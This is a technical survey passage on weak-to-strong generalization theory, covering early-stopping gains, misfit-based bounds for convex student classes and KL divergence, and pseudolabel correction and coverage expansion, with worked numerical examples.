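Oliveira and Paquette show that when a target mixes several degrees, a single stopping time can still give some gain over the teacher, even if each degree favors a different one, provided the teacher can learn every component. If k₀ is the target's highest degree and α > k₀, then any stopping degree with k₀ ≤ γ < α gives a student whose error is smaller than its teacher's by a power of d, whatever the sizes of the target's components.

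The range of useful stopping times starts at k₀ because a student that stops there has learned the whole target. It ends at α because most of the teacher's random error lies beyond that point. A student that trains past α copies a fixed fraction of that error, so the ratio L_ST/L_TE no longer shrinks as d grows.

The size of the guaranteed gain depends on where in the range the student stops. Without logarithms, L_ST/L_TE is at most of order

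d^(−(α−k₀)) + d^(−2(α−γ)).

Oliveira and Paquette state the guarantee with only the first term, but their phase formula shows that the second term is larger past the halfway point. For γ = 4 in the table above, the first term alone would give a ratio of d^−3, but the actual ratio is d^−2. The student still gains a power of d, so the range of useful stopping times is still correct.

This range is wide when the teacher is good. It runs from training times of about d^(k₀+1) to about d^(α+1), so the ratio of its end to its start is about d^(α−k₀). For a target of a single degree, that ratio is about 1/L_TE, which is on the order of a hundred for a teacher with an error of 0.01. Quadratic improvement lasts for a shorter range, with a ratio of about 1/√L_TE, or about ten for the same teacher.

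Stopping before k₀ can also work, depending on the coefficients. The student misses the part of the target above degree γ, so its error is at least the average square of that part. The gain grows with d only if this lower bound is negligible compared with L_TE. The same condition applies when the target has components beyond the teacher's capacity, and in that case the condition can fail at every stopping time.

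### A component the teacher cannot learn

Oliveira and Paquette construct two targets to show what can go wrong. Each combines a large component of degree 2 with a small one of degree 4:

target = √(1 − w) · (a harmonic of degree 2) + √w · (a harmonic of degree 4),

where w is the small component's share of the target's average square.

In one case the teacher has d³ units and w is c/d for some constant c. The teacher learns the degree-2 component with an error of order 1/d. It doesn't have the capacity to learn degree 4, so it misses nearly all of the small degree-4 component, which adds an error of about c/d. Its total error is of order 1/d and tends to zero as the dimension grows, so it is a good teacher judged by error alone.

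The student can't reduce the teacher's error by more than a constant factor. Stopping after degree 2 reduces the error on the large component to order 1/d², but the c/d error from the missing degree-4 component remains. The student trains only on the teacher's labels, which contain almost no trace of that component, so changing the training time can't recover it. If c is chosen so that the two parts of the teacher's error are equal, the best student's error tends to half of the teacher's.

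In the two-direction example, only a tenth of the teacher's error comes from the shortfall that the student can never make up. Here, the missing component accounts for a fixed fraction of the error no matter how large the dimension is. A low teacher error therefore does not guarantee a large gain, because the gain depends on whether the teacher has learned every part of the target.

### Components that need different stopping times

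In the other case the teacher has d⁵ units, enough to learn both degrees, and w is only of order d^−5. The teacher's error is of order d^−3, almost all of it from the large component. The best student error is of order d^−5, larger than the d^−6 that quadratic improvement would give, even though either component alone would allow quadratic improvement.

If the student stops after learning degree 2, its error on the large component is of order d^−6. But it has not learned the small component, which leaves an error of w, or order d^−5. To remove that error, it has to train about d² times longer, until it learns degree 4. By then it has also copied the teacher's random error in degree 4, which came from fitting the large component, and this error is also of order d^−5.

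The student cannot avoid this trade-off, because the small component and the random error have the same degree. They share an eigenvalue, so the student learns both at the same speed. Let y be the fraction of the degree-4 predictions that the student has not yet learned, which falls from 1 to 0 during training. The student's error is then at least

w · y² + A · (1 − y)²,

where A is the size of the teacher's random error in degree 4, also of order d^−5. No value of y makes both terms small. If w and A are equal, the best choice is to stop halfway, at y = ½, where each term is a quarter of w and the total is w/2. That is half the error from stopping much earlier or somewhat later, but it is still of order d^−5.

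The student still improves on its teacher by a factor of order d², as the guaranteed range requires. Early stopping works well here, but less well than it would for either component alone, because of a component that makes up only about one part in d⁵ of the target. How fast the student's error falls as the teacher improves therefore depends on the target as well as on the networks, since L_ST here is of order L_TE^(5/3) even at the best possible stopping time.

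### What the results assume

All these results concern the deterministic equivalents, which are formulas for the errors. They apply to actual ReLU networks only if the ratio of the true errors to the formulas' values tends to 1 as the dimension grows. Oliveira and Paquette assume this as part of Gaussian universality.

With the assumption, the deterministic equivalents show a gain for teachers with more than about d^(k₀) units. The bound of Medvedev and colleagues holds without it but needs about d^(2k₀) units. Their bound also covers a fixed input dimension d, whereas the deterministic equivalents apply only as d goes to infinity.

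The choice of ReLU seems less important. When the target has a single degree, Oliveira and Paquette derive the same quadratic improvement for other activations that have a component of that degree. Tanh has only odd-degree components, so with tanh units neither model learns anything about a target of degree 2. Oliveira and Paquette expect the phases and the two mixed examples to carry over to other activations, but have not worked this out.

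The student is also infinitely wide, and both models train on unlimited data. A finite student would add random error from its own units. Oliveira and Paquette expect this error to stop mattering once the student is wide enough relative to its teacher, but they don't determine the required width. With limited data, the student would also have sampling error, which might shorten or shift the range of useful stopping times.

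In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) remove both idealizations by giving the teacher and student finite widths and finite samples, but they train both with a ridge penalty instead of early stopping. Under a concentration assumption on the features, they prove a deterministic equivalent for the student's error, with explicit bounds on the approximation. The student's error can fall faster with the amount of data than the teacher's, unless the teacher was already optimally tuned. This student needs no early stopping, whereas Wu and colleagues identify early stopping as the only possible source of a gain in the model of Medvedev and colleagues.

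## Bounds from student–teacher disagreement, which need no early stopping

Charikar and colleagues study a student model that cannot represent some of its teacher's mistakes, so it can outperform the teacher even when fully trained. In the setting Medvedev and colleagues study, the student can represent all of its teacher's mistakes, so training has to stop before it learns them.

### The misfit theorem

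In their setting, the strong model has a fixed pretrained representation, which turns each input into a list of features. Training on weak labels changes only how the student computes its prediction from those features. All the functions it could end up with form the student's class. The theorem has three conditions:

- The class is convex (closed under weighted averages).
- The class contains the target f. This condition is known as realizability.
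- The student S is the function in the class with the smallest misfit to the teacher T.

Then

L_ST ≤ L_TE − misfit.

Retraining only the last linear layer of a network satisfies the first condition, because an average of linear functions is linear. The theorem holds for any teacher, however badly trained it is and whatever mistakes it makes.

The proof is geometric. Treat T, S and f as points, with the average squared difference between two functions as the squared distance between them. S is then the projection of T onto the class, meaning the closest point to T. Since T − f = (T − S) + (S − f), squaring and averaging gives

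L_TE = misfit + L_ST + 2 · average of (T − S)(S − f).

The theorem follows if the last average, the cross term, is not negative. To see that it isn't, move a small fraction u of the way from S towards f. Convexity keeps the new point inside the class, and its squared distance from T is

misfit + 2u · average of (T − S)(S − f) + u² · L_ST.

This cannot be less than the misfit, because S is the closest point. Subtracting the misfit and dividing by u leaves 2 · average of (T − S)(S − f) + u · L_ST ≥ 0 for every small u, so the average must be at least zero.

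The triangle with corners T, S and f has an angle of at least 90 degrees at S, so Pythagoras's theorem becomes an inequality. If the class is a linear space, it also contains the points reached by moving from S directly away from f, so the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the gain equals the misfit.

### A smaller class in place of a stopping time

In the two-direction example, the target is (1, 0) and the teacher predicts (0.9, 0.3), with an error of 0.10. Suppose the student can use only the first direction. Its class is a line that contains the target, and the point on that line closest to the teacher is (0.9, 0). The fully trained student therefore has a misfit of 0.09 and an error of 0.01, exactly as the theorem predicts.

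This is slightly better than the 0.0106 that the unrestricted student reached at its best stopping time. The restricted student also doesn't need early stopping, because its error falls throughout training.

A student with both directions also satisfies all three conditions, but it ends up copying its teacher exactly, so its misfit and gain are both zero.

The restriction on the class thus keeps the student from learning the teacher's mistake, as early stopping did before. Choosing the class takes similar luck or knowledge, because it has to exclude the mistake and keep the target. A student limited to the second direction would learn (0, 0.3), with an error of 1.09.

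### Why the bound fails for an early-stopped student

An early-stopped student also has a misfit, but subtracting it from the teacher's error doesn't reliably give the student's error. At t = 0, the untrained student predicts zero and has a misfit of 0.90, so the subtraction gives an impossible error of −0.80, while the true error is 1.

The table compares misfit with gain (L_TE − L_ST) for the student that can use both directions. The last row shows the restricted student.

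| Student | Misfit | Gain over the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Both directions, t = 0 | 0.90 | −0.90 |
| Both directions, t = 1 | 0.198 | −0.086 |
| Both directions, t = 2 | 0.101 | 0.051 |
| Both directions, t = 5 | 0.081 | 0.089 |
| Both directions, t = 50 | 0.033 | 0.076 |
| Both directions, fully trained | 0 | 0 |
| First direction only, fully trained | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The gain is smaller than the misfit until about t = 3.6. Before then, much of the misfit is correct signal the student has not yet learned. At t = 1, more than half of the misfit lies in the first direction, where the teacher is nearly right. The restricted student's misfit, by contrast, consists entirely of the teacher's mistake.

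The proof fails because the partly trained student is not the projection of the teacher onto the student's class. The student could still move closer to the teacher, which at first also brings it closer to the target.

Li and Cai give an exact formula that covers both kinds of student. It comes from squaring their general version of the filter identity, which holds for any student that depends linearly on its labels. Write A for the operation that turns labels into a trained student, so that S = A(T). With E = T − f for the teacher's error and b = f − A(f) for what the same training would miss if it used true labels, the identity is S − f = A(E) − b, and therefore

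L_ST = average of b² + average of A(E)² − 2 · average of A(E) · b.

The first term is the student's error with true labels, and the second is the teacher's error after the student has filtered it. The third is a cross term that depends on whether the two errors reinforce or cancel each other. In the example they reinforce each other, because the teacher's first coefficient is too low and unfinished training lowers it further. At t = 1.3, the first two terms add up to 0.080, which is below the teacher's error, but the cross term adds 0.040, so the student's error is still higher than the teacher's.

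Li and Cai prove that the cross term vanishes for every target and every teacher error only if A is an orthogonal projection, the operation that finds the closest point in a linear space. If the student multiplies each coefficient by some number m, the cross term in each direction is proportional to m(1 − m), which is zero only when m is 0 or 1. A projection uses only these two values, keeping some directions whole and dropping the rest, whereas early stopping and ridge regression keep a fraction of each.

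When the gap between eigenvalues is large, a student stopped at a good time is close to a projection onto the fast directions, so gain and misfit are similar at t = 5.

The theorem can also cover an early-stopped student exactly if we replace the student's class with a smaller one. In the model of Medvedev and colleagues, the student at time t is the closest function to the teacher among those whose sum of S_k²/(exp(λ_k t) − 1) is no larger than the student's. These functions form an ellipsoid, which is convex, so the proof works once the ellipsoid contains the target. At t = 0 it contains only the zero function. In the example, it first contains the target a little after t = 4, and from then on the gain is at least the misfit. But checking this condition requires knowing the target.

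A weaker relation between misfit and gain holds at every stopping time. By the triangle inequality, √L_ST is at least √L_TE − √misfit, so a student that differs little from its teacher can improve on it only slightly. At t = 500 the misfit is 0.000004, which limits the gain to 0.0013, and the actual gain is 0.0012. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for classification, where the two models' errors differ by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. The paper's advice against excessive training is based on this limit. Disagreement is therefore necessary for a gain, but sufficient only under conditions like those of the misfit theorem.

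### When the class misses the target

Real students rarely have a class that contains the target exactly. Let ε be the lowest error of any function in the class. Charikar and colleagues prove that, with n weak labels and with probability at least 1 − δ,

L_ST ≤ L_TE − misfit + O(√ε) + O((C/n)^(1/4)) + O((log(1/δ)/n)^(1/4)),

where C measures the complexity of the class, and all the functions involved are bounded. The sampling terms shrink slowly, since halving them takes 16 times as many labels.

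The √ε term can easily be larger than the misfit. If the teacher is still (0.9, 0.3) and the student still uses only the first direction, but the target is now (0.98, 0.2), the teacher's second coefficient of 0.3 is mostly correct. The student discards it and ends with an error of 0.046, nearly three times the teacher's 0.016, although its misfit is still 0.09.

Li and Cai's formula for projection onto a linear class gives the gain as the part of the teacher's error outside the class, minus ε. Here that is 0.01 − 0.04, a loss of 0.03. The misfit measures everything the student discards, whether error or signal, and Li and Cai show that the two cannot in general be distinguished from unlabelled data alone.

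### Measured gain and misfit in regression

Charikar and colleagues first tested the theorem on synthetic data. The true features came from a random five-layer network, and each of 100 tasks was a linear function of them. The teacher used features from a two-layer network, and the student used features from an eight-layer network, both pretrained on related tasks. Across tasks, the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit.

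Because the students were linear in their features, equality follows from geometry alone when the student class contains the target and training finds the closest point. The close match is therefore mainly evidence that the eight-layer features were good enough for the class to approximately contain the target.

Reversing the roles supports this reading. When the eight-layer network taught the two-layer one, the student's error exceeded its teacher's by about the misfit. The same happened with the original roles when the networks had little pretraining data, because the larger network then learned worse features than the smaller one. A large misfit can mean a large gain or a large loss, depending on which model has the better representation.

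The relation was looser on real data. Charikar and colleagues used three datasets of molecular properties, with a pretrained chemistry model called MolBERT as the student and eight much smaller transformers as teachers. If the extra terms are negligible, the teacher's error minus the misfit should be an upper limit on the student's error. The student's average error was above this limit for all eight teachers on all three datasets. On the water-solubility dataset, the limit was negative for four teachers, even though a squared error cannot be negative.

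The limit was still useful for choosing between teachers, although misfit overstated the gain from each. On two of the datasets, the student with the lowest limit also had the lowest true error. On the third, that student had an error of 5.0, while the best student had 3.8.

The experiments also tested non-convex classes, made by adding a tanh, ReLU or sigmoid function after the linear layer. On synthetic data, the gain still followed the misfit closely. Convexity may therefore matter more to the proof than in practice, while realizability clearly matters in both.

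### Classification and the order of the KL divergence

Most language-model experiments concern classification, where models predict probabilities and squared error is not the usual loss. The standard measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a yes-or-no label, with probability p according to one model and q according to the other, it is

KL(p‖q) = p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

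The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is zero when p = q, but in general it differs from KL(q‖p). Standard training on weak labels minimizes cross-entropy, which is equivalent to minimizing KL(T‖S), where the teacher T comes first.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the theorem to Bregman divergences, a family that includes both squared error and KL divergence. A Bregman divergence starts from a strictly convex function φ and measures how far φ at one point lies above its tangent at another. These divergences obey a version of the Pythagorean inequality, but the order of the arguments matters. For classification, the student has to minimize KL(S‖T), with itself first. If its class is convex and contains the target, then on average over inputs

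KL(f‖S) ≤ KL(f‖T) − KL(S‖T).

An example shows the effect of the order. Two inputs are equally common, and the true probability of a positive label is 0.95 on both. The teacher predicts 0.5 on one and 0.99 on the other, and the student must give both inputs the same probability.

- Minimizing KL(S‖T) gives a prediction of 0.909. The average divergence from the truth falls from the teacher's 0.268 to 0.012, a gain of 0.256, which is exactly the misfit.
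- Minimizing KL(T‖S) gives the teacher's average, 0.745. The gain is only 0.119, although KL(S‖T) is 0.370.

Standard training is sometimes more accurate. If the true probability were 0.745, a student trained the standard way would be exactly right, while one trained in the reversed order would be off by 0.114. But only the reversed order guarantees a gain as large as the misfit.

Convexity is harder to satisfy here than in regression. A logistic classifier passes a linear function through a sigmoid to get a probability, and the average of two such classifiers is usually not a logistic classifier. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of k classifiers on top of the strong model's features. They prove that the inequality holds up to an error of order 1/√k if the class contains the target and its predictions stay away from 0 and 1.

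Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested this with k = 100 on four language datasets, with GPT-2 as the teacher and three larger GPT-2 models as students. Every student had a lower test loss than its teacher, and larger students had both more misfit and more gain. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, as in the molecular experiments. They attribute much of this gap to a failure of realizability, because the students had a substantial loss even when trained on true labels. When they scored both models against the best strong model's predictions instead of the true labels, the gain came much closer to the misfit. That supports their explanation, but the smaller gain on true labels is the one that matters for getting correct answers.

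Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, independently proved the same inequality for KL divergence. They also extended it to finite data and an imperfect class by adding terms of order 1/√n and √ε. In their experiments, GPT-2 models learned from weak labels which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Students trained with the reversed KL loss were more accurate than those trained with the standard one in all 12 combinations of models and datasets.

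These results provide little evidence about whether the reversed loss removes the need for early stopping, because Yao and colleagues also limited each model's training to a single pass through the data to reduce overfitting.

The advantage of the reversed order also varies between datasets. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared standard and reversed cross-entropy for six pairs of GPT-2 and Qwen models. The reversed loss gave higher accuracy for all six pairs on a dataset about helpful replies, but for only one on a dataset about harmless replies.

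### A bound for any student

Xu and colleagues also prove a version of the misfit bound that requires neither a convex class nor realizability. The price is an extra term. They average over repetitions of the whole experiment, each with a new teacher and a new student. Different teachers may lead to the same student, and the average of the teachers that could have produced a given student S is its posterior mean teacher, written here as T̄. For squared loss, on average over repetitions,

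L_ST ≤ L_TE − misfit + 2 · √(L_ST · D),

where D is the average of (S − T̄)². The bound follows from the cross term in the proof of the misfit theorem. Averaging over all the teachers compatible with S replaces T with T̄, and the cross term cannot then be larger in size than √(L_ST · D).

In the coin-flip version of the two-direction example, the teacher is equally likely to be (0.9, 0.3) or (0.9, −0.3). A student limited to the first direction learns (0.9, 0) from either one, so the teacher can't be identified from the student. The posterior mean teacher is then also (0.9, 0), D is zero, and the guaranteed gain is the full misfit of 0.09. A fully trained student with both directions matches its teacher exactly, so D and the misfit are both zero, and so is the guaranteed gain.

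Unlike the earlier theorem, this bound also applies to an early-stopped student, because it assumes nothing about how the student was trained. At t = 0 the student is zero whatever its teacher was, so T̄ is (0.9, 0) and D is 0.81. The right-hand side is then 0.10 − 0.90 + 1.80 = 1, which is exactly the student's error. At t = 5 the bound is much looser. The student's second coefficient is only ±0.015, but its sign identifies the teacher, so T̄ equals T and D equals the misfit. The right-hand side is about 0.08, while the true error is 0.0115. The bound still proves that the student beats its teacher, but it greatly understates the improvement.

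T̄ is usually impossible to compute, so Xu and colleagues approximated it by averaging the predictions of several teachers trained on separate data. Students trained on the averaged labels had lower test loss than students trained on a single teacher's labels, mainly because their predictions varied less between runs. This agrees with the theory but is weak evidence for it, since averaged labels tend to be more accurate regardless of the student.

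Xu and colleagues also give a case where a fully trained student approaches T̄ without averaging. The teacher is linear with random weights, each with variance B. The student is a very wide random-feature network trained with a fixed ridge penalty. The number of weak labels is γ times the number of teacher weights, with γ below 1. As the networks grow, the misfit tends to B(1 − γ) and the extra term tends to zero, so the student is guaranteed to improve on its teacher by B(1 − γ).

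This case does not depend on early stopping or on a class too small to contain the teacher. The student fails to copy its teacher because it has too few labels, and the guaranteed gain disappears as γ approaches 1. However, the case is favorable because the assumptions make the average teacher's predictions tend to zero as the number of weights grows. Nearly everything the student fails to copy is therefore random variation between teachers.

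## Pseudolabel correction and coverage expansion from similar examples

Lang and colleagues' theory of classification relies on the student's tendency to give similar examples the same label, which keeps the student from copying all of its teacher's mistakes. The teacher may leave some examples unlabelled, so the student can do better than its teacher in two ways. In pseudolabel correction, it has a lower error than the teacher on the examples the teacher labelled. In coverage expansion, it does well on the unlabelled examples, although it never trained on them.

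The "incredible" and "horrible" rule from the first section illustrates both. In the experiments, it labels a film review by whichever word occurs more often, and leaves the review unlabeled if it contains neither word or equally many of both. The rule covers only 6% of reviews in the standard IMDb dataset. Among those, it correctly labels 89.5% of the negative reviews and 67.1% of the positive ones. It mislabels one negative review that describes watching the film as "an incredible burden".

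### Neighbourhoods, robustness and expansion

An example's neighbourhood is the set of examples that count as similar to it. For reviews, Lang and colleagues use paraphrases, so a version of the review above that says "a horrible burden" is a neighbour of the original. Both are negative, but the rule gives them opposite labels.

A student is robust at an example if it gives the same label to that example and all its neighbours. If a student correctly labels the "horrible burden" review and is robust there, it must also correctly label the neighbouring "incredible burden" review, and so disagree with its teacher on that review.

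Expansion describes how many of the teacher's mistakes have neighbours with correct weak labels. Within one true class, such as the negative reviews, the covered examples are split into good ones, which have correct weak labels, and bad ones, which have wrong ones. Under (c, q)-expansion, if a group contains a share p of the good examples and p is above q, then more than a share c · p of the bad examples have a neighbour in that group. For example, if c = 0.8 and q is below 0.5, more than 40% of the bad examples have a neighbour in a group containing half of the good ones. The condition only has to hold for groups of good examples on which some available student is both correct and robust.

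### The pseudolabel correction theorem

Of every 100 covered negative reviews, the teacher's rule labels about 89 correctly and 11 incorrectly. The measured expansion for this class is c = 0.848. Suppose a student is robust everywhere and correct on all 89 correctly labelled reviews. Then at least 84.8% of the mislabelled reviews, or 9.3 of the 11, have a correctly labelled neighbour, and the student gets these right too. The student therefore makes at most 1.7 mistakes, compared with the teacher's 11.

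The students in the experiment disagreed with the rule on up to 12 reviews in 100. A robust student that disagreed that often could do somewhat worse. At worst, it would correct 9 of the rule's mistakes and make 3 new ones on good reviews, for a total of 5 errors.

The general theorem also covers students that are not robust everywhere. Let α, which earlier stood for the teacher's capacity, now be the teacher's error rate on the covered examples of one class. Let the disagreement be the share of these examples on which the student's label differs from the weak label, and let r be the share at which the student is not robust. Then

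student error ≤ disagreement + α · (1 − 3c/2) + r · 2α/(1 − 2α).

Without expansion, the student's error could be as high as disagreement + α, because it might keep all of the teacher's mistakes and add a new one wherever it disagrees. Expansion lowers this limit because many of the disagreements must then be corrections. The last term accounts for examples where the student is not robust, because a correct label there may not carry over to neighbouring examples. For the negative reviews and r = 0, the formula gives 0.09. Lang and colleagues also prove a tighter but less readable version, which gives the 5 errors in 100 counted above.

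The simpler theorem applies only if the threshold q is below ¾ · (1 − 2α) and the student disagrees with the teacher or is non-robust on at most a fraction (1 − α + 3cα)/4 of the class. For the negative reviews, these limits are 0.585 and 0.292.

The theorem doesn't depend on training time, so it applies equally to a student that stopped early and to one that trained to convergence, as long as both meet the preconditions. For a given r, the bound improves as the student fits the weak labels better, but there is a limit to how well a robust student can fit them. In the example, it has to disagree with the rule on at least 9.3 reviews in 100, and at that minimum all its disagreements are corrections. The bound therefore only seems to conflict with the misfit theorem, in which more disagreement guarantees a larger gain.

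When c = 1 and the student is robust everywhere, the tighter bound becomes (disagreement − α)/(1 − 2α). Lang and colleagues show that this is a classical result about co-training, a method in which two models learn from separate parts of each input. The classical result requires the two parts to be independent within each class, and the expansion condition relaxes this requirement.

### What an exact copy would require

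Suppose a student reproduces every weak label in a class, so it is right on all the good examples and wrong on all the bad ones. If it were robust on more than a share q of the good examples, expansion would guarantee that some bad example has a neighbour among those robust examples. Robustness would make the student give both the same label, so it would label the bad example correctly, contradicting the assumption that it copies the teacher.

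The copying student must therefore be non-robust on at least a share 1 − q of the good examples, or (1 − q)(1 − α) of the whole class. A student can copy the teacher exactly only if it gives different labels to neighbouring examples across much of the class.

The theorem leads to the same conclusion with a weaker bound. For an exact copy, the disagreement is 0 and the student's error is α, so the inequality becomes r ≥ ¾ · c · (1 − 2α), which is about 0.50 when c = 0.848 and α = 0.11. But the theorem only applies if r is at most 0.292, so a copying student must violate this precondition and be non-robust on more than 29% of the covered negative reviews. The direct argument raises this bound to 37% if q is as large as the theorem allows, and to nearly 89% if q is close to zero.

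These percentages are less demanding than they sound, because a single paraphrase with a different label makes the student non-robust at an example. Lang and colleagues therefore also prove a version that tolerates exceptions, in which a student is η-robust at an example if at most a share η of the neighbours get a different label. This version needs a stricter expansion condition, which must still hold after a share η of the connections between neighbours is removed. If c were still 0.848 for η = 0.1, a student that copied its teacher exactly would have to give different labels to more than a tenth of the neighbours at over 29% of the reviews. That guarantees different labels for only about 3% of neighbouring pairs, so a student can copy its teacher and still look consistent on average.

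### A student that copies and one that doesn't

Lang and colleagues used the rule's labels to train the two students from the first section: the bag-of-words model, which weights individual words, and the linear classifier that uses SentenceBERT. The table shows their test accuracy in percent. The SentenceBERT student's figures are averages over five runs.

| Reviews | Rule | Bag-of-words student | SentenceBERT student |
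|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, covered | 89.5 | 89.5 | 95.5 |
| Positive, covered | 67.1 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| Negative, uncovered | no label | 100 | 85.8 |
| Positive, uncovered | no label | 0 | 74.9 |
| All | – | 50.1 | 81.8 |

The bag-of-words student copied the rule exactly and classified every uncovered review as negative. The same kind of model reached 84.9% when trained on true labels, compared with 89.4% for the SentenceBERT classifier, so the student had the capacity to do better. But a model that relies on two words is not robust, because its prediction changes when a paraphrase swaps one for the other, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to it.

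The SentenceBERT student could not fit the weak labels exactly. This is consistent with the theory, since SentenceBERT tends to give paraphrases similar vectors, which a linear classifier then tends to label the same way. The comparison with word counts doesn't isolate the effect of robustness, though, because SentenceBERT's vectors also contain knowledge from pretraining that the word counts lack.

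### Measuring expansion

To measure expansion, Lang and colleagues needed a correctly labelled neighbour for each review the rule mislabelled. A paraphrase model first removed "horrible" and "incredible" from the review. GPT-4 then rewrote one sentence to include the word that matches the review's true sentiment. A classifier trained on true labels filtered out any version whose sentiment had changed.

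The estimate of c for each student is the student's accuracy on these rewrites divided by its accuracy on the good reviews. Lang and colleagues trained five students on different subsets of the data and took the lowest estimate. The next table gives that estimate, along with the highest disagreement and highest student error from the five runs.

| Covered reviews | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
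| Teacher error, α | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Expansion, c | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Disagreement with weak labels | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Bound on student error | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student error | 0.04 | 0.35 |

For the negative reviews, the bound on the student's error is below the teacher's error, and the student corrected many of the teacher's mistakes. For the positive reviews, the bound is above the teacher's error, and the student's error of 0.35 was slightly higher than the teacher's 0.33. The lower expansion for positive reviews explains the difference. With c = 0.497 and a disagreement of 0.29, a robust student might correct only 12 of the teacher's 33 mistakes per 100 reviews while adding 17 new ones.

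The bound therefore separates the class with correction from the class without it. The lack of correction in the second class is less clear than it seems, because the 0.35 error comes from the worst run. The average error on covered positive reviews was 0.31, slightly lower than the teacher's, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 between runs. For negative reviews, the average error of 0.045 is slightly higher than the supposed worst case of 0.04, so the two sets of figures don't match exactly.

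The bounds in the table also omit the non-robustness term, as Lang and colleagues' calculations did. On the negative reviews, the tighter theorem would still guarantee correction if the student were non-robust on up to about a quarter of them. On the positive reviews, the bound is already too high to guarantee correction, and any non-robustness would raise it further.

The estimate of c may be too high. The theorem requires the smallest expansion over all the groups that the student class can produce. Lang and colleagues prove that a finite sample is enough to estimate this minimum, but finding the group that attains it is intractable, so they searched only among the five students they trained. None of these students copied the teacher, so applying c = 0.848 to a student that does is an extrapolation.

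Even so, their condition is easier to satisfy than the one behind an earlier bound for self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. That bound requires expansion in the other direction, from the student's mistakes on bad examples to good examples. For the positive reviews, this expansion must be above 0.49, but the measured value was 0.32.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) also tests the theory outside language, applying the correction bound to a network that outlines cell nuclei in brain images. The bound held, but at 0.32 it was nearly twice the network's actual error of 0.17, which was lower than its teacher's.

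### Examples without a label

The coverage theorem works in a similar way, but starts from the uncovered examples. Suppose the student is robust at an uncovered review. If it mislabels the review, it gives the same wrong label to the review's good neighbours, and so disagrees with their weak labels. If it labels the review correctly, it disagrees with the weak labels of the bad neighbours instead. Since good examples outnumber bad ones, mistakes on uncovered reviews cause more disagreement than correct answers do. Low disagreement therefore implies few mistakes.

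The theorem assumes that the student's robust mistakes expand to good examples and its robust correct answers to bad ones, both with the same c and q. With r now standing for the share of uncovered examples at which the student is not robust,

error on uncovered examples ≤ (1 + α/(1 − 2α)) · r + max(q, (disagreement − cα)/(c(1 − 2α))).

The cα in the numerator is the disagreement a robust student would have even if it labelled every uncovered example correctly, so only disagreement beyond that is evidence of mistakes. The formula includes q because groups smaller than q need not expand, so a small group of mistakes can go undetected. The result requires disagreement + r to be below c(1 − q − α).

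Lang and colleagues measured the two kinds of expansion separately and used a version of the theorem that allows them to differ. For uncovered positive reviews, expansion was 0.75 towards good examples and 0.55 towards bad ones. The error bound was 0.33, and the highest error in five runs was 0.29. For uncovered negative reviews, expansion was 0.16 towards good examples and 0.98 towards bad ones. The error bound was 0.37, and the highest error was 0.16. Both errors are much lower than the 0.5 expected from guessing, although the rule had labelled only 6% of reviews.

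These bounds again assume that the student is perfectly robust. This assumption matters a lot for the negative reviews because their expansion towards good examples is so low. By the inequality in the proof, each percentage point of non-robustness would add about four points to the bound, so non-robustness on 4% of these reviews would make the bound worse than guessing.

One can partly choose a teacher's coverage by discarding the labels it is unsure about. The remaining labels are usually more accurate, which lowers α. But *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) warns that strict filtering can make the covered examples so different from the uncovered ones that the expansion assumption fails.

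### How early stopping could help

Early stopping could help a student meet the conditions of these theorems by ending training before it learns to label neighbouring examples differently. This is an inference from Lang and colleagues' bounds, and they don't prove it.

In the correction bound, further training lowers the disagreement but may raise r, which has a coefficient of 2α/(1 − 2α), or 0.28 for the negative reviews. More training therefore improves the bound for these reviews only if the disagreement falls by more than 0.28 points for each point that r rises.

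A classification version of the two-direction example shows this happening. Each input's component along the first direction is its true label, +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its second component is independent of the first and equals 0 with probability 30/32, 4 with probability 1/32 and −4 with probability 1/32, so its average square is still 1. The student trains on the teacher's numerical predictions, and the sign of each prediction gives the predicted label. Two inputs are neighbours if they have the same first component.

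The teacher still predicts with coefficients (0.9, 0.3). If the first component is +1 and the second is −4, its prediction is 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3, which has the wrong sign. The teacher mislabels one input in 32 in each class. A student that copies the teacher is not robust at any input, because every input has a neighbour with the other label.

The early-stopped student avoids this. Until about t = 139, its second coefficient is less than a quarter of its first, so the second component cannot change the sign of the student's output, and the student is correct and robust on every input. After that, it makes all of the teacher's mistakes and is no longer robust on any input.

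This works only because neighbours differ in the direction the student learns slowly. A student restricted to the first direction, like the one in the last section, would stay robust no matter how long it trained.

The review experiments can't show whether early stopping matters, because all five SentenceBERT students used weight decay, which keeps the weights small, and stopped training based on how well they fit held-out weak labels. That stopping rule would not have prevented copying by itself, since an exact copy of the teacher also fits held-out weak labels perfectly. Lang and colleagues say that choosing the stopping point with true labels, a common practice, brings a large gain, but they deliberately avoided it.

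One can also train for robustness directly. *DC-W2S* (2026) does this for models that grade the steps of biological reasoning, and proves that requiring robustness adds no complexity penalty to its generalization bound. In practice the benefit may be small. Adversarial training penalizes a model for changing its answer on nearby inputs, but Lang and colleagues cite experiments in which it did little to improve correction or coverage. This suggests that ordinary pretrained students are often robust enough, or that the method enforces robustness on the wrong neighbours.

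### Examples with both easy and hard patterns

Expansion requires good examples that resemble the bad ones, but doesn't specify where they come from. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) proposes overlap examples as a source. It assumes that some examples contain an easy pattern, which both models can use, and some contain a hard pattern, which only the student can use. Overlap examples contain both.

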